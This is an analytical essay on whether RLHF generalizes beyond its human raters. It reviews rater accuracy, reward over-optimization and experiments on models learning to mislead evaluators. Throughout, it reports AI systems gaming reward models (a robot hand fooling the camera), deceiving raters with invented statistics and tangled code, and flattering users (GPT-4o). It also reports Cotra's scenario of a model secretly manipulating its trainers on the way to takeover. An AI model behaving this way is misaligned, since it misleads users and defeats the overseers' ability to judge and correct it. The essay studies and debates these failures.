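$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

The majority is thus right 83.7% of the time.

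Five raters who are all right on the same 70% of items and wrong on the other 30% would each score 70% when tested individually, just like the first five. But their majority vote would also be right only 70% of the time, and adding 5,000 more raters like them would not improve it.

Real raters probably make both kinds of error. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contain tempting wrong answers. Overall accuracy is again 70%. A majority of five gets 78.6% right. As the developer adds raters, this figure levels off near 80%, because the majority is right on nearly all of the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all of the tempting ones. A developer therefore can't tell from average accuracy alone how much additional ratings will help.

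When most pairs get only one rating, as they did for InstructGPT, the averaging happens inside the reward model. Results from Christiano and colleagues suggest that this works, though it takes more data. They compared human labels with error-free labels computed from the true reward. On their standard robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the error-free ones to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well or slightly worse, often matching a set of error-free labels that was 40% smaller.

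The exception was the game Q*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect the short clips were confusing and hard to evaluate. More labels might not have solved this, since a clip that leaves out what one rater needs to see will mislead other raters too.

Averaging also complicates the interpretation of weak-to-strong experiments, because it can produce a positive PGR by itself. Imagine that the student is just a table with one row per question. Each question gets five independent labels, each with a 70% chance of being right, and the table stores the most common one. The supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the table's is 83.7%, and a table filled in with correct labels would reach 100%:

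$$\text{PGR} = \frac{83.7 - 70}{100 - 70} \approx 0.46.$$

With eleven labels per question, PGR rises to 0.74. The table has no pretraining and no knowledge of any kind. If the supervisor instead makes the same mistake every time a question comes up, PGR is zero however many labels the table receives. A positive PGR is therefore evidence of elicitation only if something rules out averaging. (Burns and colleagues' weak supervisor labelled each question once, so their students could average only over questions that resembled one another.)

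### Where judging stops being easier

A rater can see all of a backflip in a second or two. A program with thousands of lines is harder to judge, because one faulty line can ruin it and the reviewer has to check every line. Writers can also stick to designs that are easy to understand, while reviewers have to assess whatever program they are given. For instance, a programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

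Leike concedes several exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a signature is genuine. Flaws that someone has deliberately hidden may be much harder to find than honest mistakes. He also leaves open whether judging code is still easier when the reviewer can't run it, perhaps because it could be dangerous. Rewriting the program from scratch could then be less work than finding the flaw.

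Errors also become harder to notice as the models that make them improve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models solve more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge the solutions. The judges caught weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors, and they were less likely to recognize a correct solution when the problem was hard. Better solvers were generally better judges, though much less consistently on the easiest and hardest problems. People may differ from these model judges, but if they are similar, raters whose ability stays the same will become less accurate as the model they grade improves.

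Some judgments require expertise or evidence that no rater has. Leike describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts biological processes well but can't explain its predictions to people. If the system designed a drug, people would have to run trials to learn whether the drug was safe, and even trials might miss side effects that develop slowly.

Raters also lose their advantage if the developer asks them to write the standard instead of applying it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which is about language models, accepts the usual finding that verification is easier than generation. But it points out that listing every acceptable answer is itself a form of generation, because someone writing an answer key has to think of everything that belongs in it, not just compare answers with it. The paper also discusses an exception to the usual finding, an experiment in which models were better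 at writing checks for software than at deciding which existing checks were correct.

Someone who thinks RLHF is already weak-to-strong training can reply that the exceptions now cover much of the work that matters. Sun and colleagues note that leading models can solve open problems in research mathematics without help, and a general rater can't check such a proof in a reasonable time. Leike's remark that humans weren't yet weak supervisors is also more than two years old. The backflip and short-story examples would then show only how RLHF worked when its tasks were easy to judge.

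Defenders of the raters can answer that people don't have to find every flaw unaided. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that it is much easier to confirm a bug that somebody points out than to discover it. A second model could search the code and show the rater an input that makes the code fail. The rater would still have the easier job of judging, but would be judging the second model's finding. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, written critiques from a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

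The evidence for code is weaker. OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs and gave its critiques to people who were judging programs without being allowed to run them. Their accuracy improved on average, but the results were so noisy that the improvement could have been chance. Leike called the result a resounding "maybe". Even a clear improvement would not show that raters in ordinary RLHF are competent, because they work without an AI critic. A rater who has one may still approve bad work if the critic misses the flaw.

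A stricter policy would be to reject anything that the rater can't confirm, even with help. Leike accepts this policy and its drawback. If a program relies on the model's unexplained intuition that a certain number is prime, the developer has to throw the program out, even if the number is prime and the program works. Training under that policy would push a model away from some correct work that its raters can't follow. If models trained mainly on raters' judgments still do well on tasks where those raters couldn't have confirmed the answers, the raters' competence can't fully explain why.

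## The view that a model trained past its raters learns their errors

A model might also give wrong answers that look right to its raters and get high scores from the reward model. On the pessimistic view of RLHF, training tends towards this outcome once the work becomes too hard for raters to judge.

The reward model learns to predict raters' choices, including the mistaken ones. If invented statistics impress raters, for example, a reward model that favors both statistics and correctness will predict their choices better than one that favors only correctness, and it will reward the assistant for making up statistics. With enough capacity and ratings, the reward model can also learn raters' subtler habits.

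The model that best predicts ratings also predicts the raters' mistakes, and pessimists expect a more capable model to copy those mistakes more accurately.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that operates an imaginary vault's defences to protect a diamond. The system considers many plans, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look fine. But the system could hardly predict a doctored camera's footage without somehow representing that the camera is doctored.

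To access this knowledge, the developer trains an additional part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People label only scenes they fully understand, and the developer hopes for easy-to-hard generalization, in which the reporter also answers honestly about scenes people don't fully understand.

Two different reporters would fit the labels. The direct translator puts the system's own picture of what happened into human terms. If the system keeps track of what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports whether that spot is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. The two agree on simple scenes, but if a thief has taken the diamond and the footage still shows it, the translator reports that the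 diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there.

If the people who label the training scenes make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake. If they make none, both reporters fit perfectly and the labels can't determine which one training produces. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one proposal for favouring the translator, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a simulator depends only on the footage. But a simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations that fit the footage, and its answers would then vary without becoming more honest.

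Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for any conceivable case where a training method would fail. They didn't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator, and they thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter would generalize honestly. Their argument shows that correct labels on easy scenes don't guarantee honest answers on hard ones. This is a much weaker claim than that RLHF fails.

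A reward model in RLHF can likewise predict ratings either by judging the answer much as a careful rater would or by learning what raters tend to like. The two methods predict different ratings for answers that fool raters, and on those answers the second method has the lower loss.

### Cotra's training game

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) took the argument further. It imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, using human feedback on a wide variety of difficult tasks. By the end of training, Alex can do scientific research and has what Cotra calls situational awareness, meaning it can reason well about its training and the psychology of its trainers.

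Because people make systematic errors of judgment, deceiving them will in many cases earn Alex a higher reward than being honest. Cotra argues that training would push Alex to recognize and exploit these cases. She calls this playing the training game. Alex would always appear safe and helpful while secretly manipulating people whenever that earned more reward. A human simulator only reproduces what people would believe, whereas Alex would know what they wanted and deliberately do something else.

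Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce such models, and companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She doesn't claim that all three assumptions are true, and she describes her story as very unlikely to happen in exactly this form.

Cotra expects human feedback and obvious safety measures to be enough to deal with everyday problems in ordinary chat models, such as prejudiced remarks or erratically deleting a codebase, because companies couldn't sell a model that had them. She would therefore predict well-behaved products, so they don't count against her argument. The argument is also hard to test on current products, because a model playing the training game and an honest model would look alike wherever people can check them.

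### Searching for high scores

In a real, much simpler case from 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the method that had taught Hopper to do backflips. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it looked to the person comparing the clips as if it were holding the ball.

Anyone can tell whether a hand is holding a ball, but this rater got it wrong because the clips showed the scene from only one angle. The mistake mattered only because training was searching for movements the rater preferred. A hand moving at random would rarely line up with the ball and the camera, so the rater would have seen few misleading clips. Once one such clip won a comparison, training made the hand's position in it more common.

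This is why reinforcement learning can do more damage than fitting labels does. A reward model that is wrong about 1% of outputs looks excellent on a random sample. But reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring outputs more common, and these include the ones the reward model overrates most.

The proof-writing model from the previous section shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 10% of its attempts are correct proofs, 89% are plainly bad, and 1% are bad proofs that the reward model scores even higher than correct ones. If the developer samples $n$ attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that it is correct is

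$$0.99^{n} - 0.89^{n}.$$

The first term is the probability that none of the attempts is deceptive, and the second is the probability that none is deceptive or correct. The result is 10% with one attempt and 70% with 16, and it peaks at about 73% with 23. It then falls to 53% with 64 attempts and 8% with 256. The average score of the chosen proof rises throughout. PPO also shifts the model towards whatever scores highest, though it doesn't do this by picking the best of $n$ outputs.

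OpenAI saw a curve of this shape in its 2020 experiments on summaries. As the researchers relaxed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then declined. At the extreme, the reward model gave high scores to summaries with tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect, called reward over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and defined its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized assistants against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true reward peaked and then fell. Larger assistants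 over-optimized about as much as smaller ones. This is some evidence against the expectation that more capable assistants exploit reward models more, though all the assistants were small by today's standards.

These curves, which pessimists often cite, don't show a model learning its raters' errors. In the 2022 experiment, the raters' stand-in was right by definition, so the decline came entirely from the smaller reward models' failure to copy it. In the summary experiment, the raters noticed that the summaries had become worse. A developer can deal with this kind of failure by collecting fresh ratings of the new outputs or by stopping training earlier. Fresh ratings wouldn't have helped with the robot hand, because the raters would have approved the same trick again.

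### Training a model to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard training could cause the more serious failure, in which the raters themselves approve of wrong answers, even when no one intends the model to deceive.

They used two tasks. In the reading task, the model got a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

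Wen and colleagues finetuned two small open models on examples and then trained them with PPO. They ran the reading task with each of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they didn't have enough ratings to train a reward model. They found in a pilot study that people checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in each set. This reward predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

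New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after PPO, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

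| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

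The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The evaluators kept up their effort. Readers used their full three minutes before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Before PPO, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or argued for one answer and then the other. Afterwards, its inventions were more convincing. It supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, which persuaded an evaluator. The programs became more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests. One program passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the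 full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Accuracy then improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than PPO alone.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment reveals little about how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

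The original code cut each reading passage off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from them. The reward models didn't see the passage. So the assistant usually couldn't find out which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. Only more persuasive arguments could raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues reran the code, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

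They then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena ratings. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the assistant reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Their evidence is also incomplete. They repaired only one of the three setups, partly because they had little computing power. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would still approve more of the repaired model's wrong answers.

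They also overstate the role of the missing text. They attribute the original result entirely to it, but when they put the cut-offs back and kept the other changes, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The newer model or the reasoning step must also have made some difference. That run doesn't settle whether such a model would mislead people, because accuracy stayed close to chance and had little room to fall, and because Wen and colleagues' main claim was that approval rises while accuracy stays flat.

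The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues say in a later version of their criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. Still, the result rests on ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, and the reward came from two tests chosen to imitate people's shortcuts, not from a reward model.

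In a reply included in the same post, the original team says that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that companies without the resources of the largest laboratories may face the same limits. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, because they never rewarded or prompted it. A commenter objected that the paper presents its setup as standard practice and that readers have cited it as such.

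The reply is partly right about the reward model, because real raters often judge without the relevant evidence. But the evaluators in this study could read the passage, so the reward model was a worse judge than the people it stood in for. A rater's lack of time also doesn't explain why the assistant couldn't read the passage.

That last problem matters most for whether RLHF relies on weak-to-strong generalization. A model can correct its raters only if it has knowledge they lack, and a model that hasn't been shown the passage doesn't have the answer. The reading experiment therefore tests a case where neither the reward nor the assistant has access to the correct answer, and nobody would expect the model to generalize past its raters in that case. The repaired version is more informative. Its reward model was trained on chat users' general preferences, and optimizing against it made the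 assistant much more accurate on a specific task.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a milder form of the pattern in Wen and colleagues' results. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, from about 4% for paltering to about 10% for weasel words. These figures suggest that evaluators' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an answer is straightforward. They don't show that the model became less accurate, because a vague or padded answer can still be correct.

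### The flattering GPT-4o

A commercial product went wrong in a similar way in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (Researchers call this sycophancy.)

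OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so it probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

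This looks much more like the result of a badly chosen signal than of incompetent raters. A user who clicks thumbs-up is reacting to an answer to their own question, often about their own life. Nobody has told them to check the answer's accuracy, and they usually have no second answer to compare it with. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

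OpenAI also overruled better judgments. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the automated evaluations generally looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision and now includes tests for sycophancy in its launch process.

The episode still supports part of the pessimists' argument, because liking agreement is a systematic error and the model learned it once the reward allowed. The error also isn't confined to people clicking buttons. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues on a set of human ratings published by Anthropic. Evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing against the resulting reward models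 sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. So a better signal reduces the error but doesn't necessarily remove it.

But people can recognize flattery. OpenAI knew within two days of the full release that something had gone wrong. The people who rewarded the flattery could probably have identified it too, if someone had shown them a set of the model's answers and asked about it. A mistake that people also miss afterwards, such as a subtle flaw in a program that passes everyone's tests, would be more worrying because neither user complaints nor a tester's intuition would reveal it.

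### Which errors a model picks up

The main reply to this view is that a model needn't learn every mistake in its ratings. The argument from salience implies that it may not learn mistakes that are harder to represent than the truth. Reinforcement learning can also filter out mistakes, because it only reinforces outputs that the model produces.

The drift penalty makes this filter fairly precise. For the objective given in the first section, the best possible model would write each output with probability

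$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An output that scores one point higher than another thus becomes $e^{1/\beta}$ times more common relative to it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000.

Suppose a model starts out writing one flattering wrong answer for every ten correct ones, and the reward model scores the flattering answers one point higher. After ideal training, flattering answers would outnumber correct ones by about 2,200 to one. Now suppose the reward model would give the same advantage to an answer that offers the rater a bribe, but the model starts out writing only one of these for every billion correct answers. After training, there would be only one bribe for every 45,000 correct answers. In practice there would probably be none, because PPO would be unlikely ever to sample one and reinforce it.

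This helps explain why chat models flatter people but don't try to bribe or threaten them, even though they can describe bribery and threats when asked. Internet text is full of flattery, confident guesses and padding, so a pretrained model produces them readily. The absence of bribes is only modestly reassuring, because raters know that a chatbot can't pay. A bribe therefore wouldn't earn a high rating, and a misleading argument would work better.

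The filter also weakens as the developer optimizes harder. If $\beta$ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the factor would be about 485 million, and the ideal model would write roughly one bribe for every two correct answers. Real training stops far short of the ideal, so the exact numbers mean little for it, but the example shows how more optimization can make rare tricks common. A model that has ignored a rater's blind spot so far might therefore still learn to exploit it later.

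A second reply is that RLHF has made products better, which would be surprising if it mainly taught models to deceive. Wen and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may not be real, since companies often use human approval both to train their models and to measure progress. Developers who spot-check a model can be misled in the same way. But such errors can't explain improvements on tests with answer keys, where a persuasive wrong answer gets no credit.

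Pessimists therefore have to attribute those improvements to something other than flawed ratings, such as better pretraining, verifiable rewards, or ratings of answers that people can judge. They also have to explain why accuracy rose by 23 percentage points in the repaired reading experiment, where the reward model had learned from ordinary chat preferences.

People who believe that models generalize past their raters' mistakes have to explain why models are still sycophantic. Sycophancy is one of the simplest errors in the data, and a model that had learned what raters meant to reward would avoid it. If they answer that flattery is too common in pretraining text for this to be a fair test, they need a way to predict which errors a model will ignore. Otherwise their theory fits any outcome. People who think raters are competent can more easily explain the GPT-4o case, since users did notice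 the flattery, but they have to explain why people reward flattery when they rate one answer at a time.

All three views predict where mistakes will occur. A model that has learned its raters' errors should make mistakes on the same questions as they do, more often than its overall accuracy would suggest. Researchers can check this wherever they have both the ratings and the correct answers.

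## Are raters weaker than the models they grade?

On many tasks, models now produce better work than an ordinary rater could. It is harder to establish whether models also judge that work better than raters do, because most studies report only how often raters agree with each other. To measure how often raters are right, researchers need correct answers that don't come from other raters.

### What agreement shows

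The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, who took no screening test and rated no training data, and they agreed on 77%. The test had selected people for the first group who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at noticing harmful outputs. Screened raters didn't agree more often, though they may well be better raters.

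Later studies found similar figures. In *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, students agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, raters with university degrees agreed about 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the kind of instruction.

These numbers say little about accuracy unless we know what kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability $a$, and the raters' errors are independent. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

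$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Agreement of 73% corresponds to an accuracy of either 84% or 16%, because two raters who usually choose the worse answer agree as often as two who usually choose the better one. If raters were 84% accurate on four fifths of the comparisons and 16% accurate on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time but be right only 70% of the time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared OpenAI's raters with its researchers. A single rater matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched it 77% of the time. If the researchers had always been right and the raters' errors had been independent, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. The raters may therefore have shared some mistakes, but the researchers disagreed among themselves too often for their choices to be treated as the correct answers. The majority of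 three raters predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher could.

In an earlier project, the researchers and the raters agreed much less often. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that they made the same choice 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where chance would give 25%. The paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model has fitted their ratings.

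High agreement can be just as hard to interpret. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists and AI models assessed points that peer reviewers had made about papers in Nature-family journals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the scientists scored 0.44 with one another on whether a point was significant. The AI models scored 0.83 to 0.88 with one another, but only 0.43 to 0.55 with the scientists. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the human one, and their agreement doesn't make it better.

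### The bugs that reviewers missed

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggested a way to measure reviewers' accuracy on real tasks that have no answer key. Researchers take an answer, deliberately add a flaw, and see whether a reviewer finds it. Because they added the flaw themselves, they know it is there without relying on other reviewers' judgments.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists instead creates one list under several names, so a change made under one name appears under all of them. The contractors recorded what was wrong and checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.

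Other contractors, from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code, consult manuals and turn down tasks. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but caught far fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. If anything, the bugs favoured the humans, because the contractors who planted them had looked for bugs that an AI critic could miss.

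McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance. Reviewers wrote short reviews and made fewer comments than when they had an AI critic to help. They sometimes lacked relevant knowledge, such as of a particular Python library. And some bugs were very hard to see. Only the third reason suggests that people can't judge such code even with time and expertise, because the first concerns working habits and a different programmer could make up for the second. McAleese and colleagues think it is surely possible to find people who would beat the models. The experiment therefore shows that OpenAI's raters were worse judges than its models in practice, but it is much weaker evidence about what the best programmers could do.

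Planted bugs were also more severe on average, and harder to catch, than the naturally occurring bugs that raters had reported in ChatGPT's code. But the reported bugs are a biased sample too, because they include only bugs that someone noticed.

OpenAI also used CriticGPT to look for mistakes in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

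These percentages don't measure how many errors unaided raters miss, because CriticGPT had picked out suspicious answers for the first group and its critiques may have persuaded some contractors of problems that didn't exist. Still, McAleese and colleagues report finding hundreds of errors this way. This supports one premise of the argument that RLHF is already weak-to-strong training, namely that some labels are wrong, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT generalized past those errors.

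Another experiment used programming-contest problems, where a test suite determines whether a program works. Contractors saw one program that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running either. They were less accurate on harder problems. Researchers had to generate many candidate programs to find pairs this difficult, but a better model would more readily produce both correct programs and convincing wrong ones.

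OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, says that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot as it improves. It calls this "a fundamental limitation of RLHF" and adds that even an expert with AI help may fail on an extremely complex task. McAleese and colleagues go further in their conclusion, writing that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate models' output unaided. They cite the models' strong results on PhD-level science questions, but answering questions is a different skill from judging answers.

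Leike co-authored the paper, yet in the same year he said that humans were not yet weak supervisors. The two statements are compatible if people failed only on a minority of hard cases, which is all the modest version of the weak-to-strong view requires.

### Producing the work

Ordinary raters are clearly worse than current models at producing many kinds of answers, even answers to the grade-school problems that Sun and colleagues set. Specialists and models are more closely matched.

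*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared models with professionals in 44 occupations. OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to turn real examples of their work, such as legal documents, engineering designs and sales forecasts, into tasks. Other professionals in the same field then compared the human's work with a model's without being told which was which, though the models' style may sometimes have given them away. On 220 tasks, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and GPT-5 won 39.0%.

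By late 2025 the best models had nearly caught up with experienced professionals on self-contained computer work. The models did best on tasks that took a person less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when it had to work out context missing from the instructions. Newer models have probably overtaken professionals on more of these tasks.

A lawyer whose contract is worse than the model's may still recognize the better contract, however.

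### Judging with time

The graders in *GDPval* had the relevant expertise and spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, no more often than OpenAI's contractors did on much simpler prompts. When other experts looked again at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement is about taste, because graders considered style and layout as well as correctness.

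Bankers also agree to some extent when they judge AI work. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), 21 investment bankers rated work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When one banker found a piece of work acceptable, a second was 3.68 times more likely to find it acceptable too.

Models have become good at predicting such verdicts. OpenAI's automated grader matched the *GDPval* experts 66% of the time. In *sudo L7* (2026), which tests models on the work of senior software engineers, two engineers agreed on 85% of individual criteria, and model graders agreed with the first engineer just as often. Asked which of two attempts was better, Gemini 4 Argon matched the engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, while GPT-6 Astra matched on 9. (Where the model graders were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before giving their own, so the agreement on criteria is probably too high.)

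Studies like these can show that a model judges as well as an expert, but not better, because they treat the expert's verdict as the correct answer. A model that notices something the expert missed is marked wrong. To tell which of them is right, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the expert's opinion, such as planted bugs or test suites.

Mathematical proofs come closest to having such evidence, since careful specialists can usually settle whether a step is valid. In early 2026, the specialists still seemed to be ahead of the models here. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared human experts with AI judges on university-level proofs. The experts marked proofs down for circular reasoning or unstated assumptions, such as that a graph is connected. AI judges often noticed a fatal error but still gave generous partial credit.

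*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports a similar weakness in GPT-5. It accepted seven of 48 attempted proofs of two hard olympiad problems, though all 48 had critical errors. Giving it a reference solution didn't fix this, nor did taking the majority of five verdicts, so its errors were at least partly systematic. Later models may judge proofs better.

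Human expertise in mathematics has limits as well. The judges who graded proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. Only qualified judges could grade undergraduate-level problems. The organizers later gave the judges AI-written summaries of each proof, which the judges said made them faster and better at finding errors.

Expert and general readers can prefer different literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had people compare excerpts by professional writers with excerpts by models prompted to imitate an author's style. Readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts. General readers with a college education preferred the AI excerpts for writing quality, choosing them in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The general readers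 also barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, compared with 0.41 for the readers with writing degrees.

As in Coyne's account, whether the general readers were wrong depends on the role the developer gives them. They make a systematic error only if the developer wants the model to write prose that trained writers would admire.

### Long tasks and short ratings

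Models can now work on a task for much longer than anyone is likely to spend rating the result. METR, which measures AI capabilities, describes models by the length of task they complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

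Studies of agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, give some idea of how long rating takes. In *Counsel* (2026), people checking errors that AI judges had flagged in agents' work took about 20 minutes per run on one benchmark and 30 minutes on another that involved data-analysis code. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) took 8 to 12 minutes per run, but they could already see an AI model's evaluation. Commercial raters may take more or less time than the people in these research projects. Most of the tasks would also presumably take a person much less than 16 hours to do.

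The *GDPval* figures give a rough estimate of how long careful rating would take. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. At the same ratio, reviewing a 16-hour task would take more than four hours. Reviewing one such output for each of 33,000 prompts, the number OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, would take about 70 people working full-time for a year.

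A large developer could afford that. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a review costs $86 at median wages, and at the same hourly rate all 33,000 reviews would cost about $7 million. Highly experienced people would charge more, and comparing several outputs per prompt would multiply the total. But developers could probably still afford careful ratings for at least some long tasks, so a shortage of suitable people may be a bigger obstacle than money. Smaller research groups can afford less. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes manual annotation of 1,794 coding-agent runs, with over 63,000 steps in total, as prohibitively expensive. Instead, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and two people checked them.

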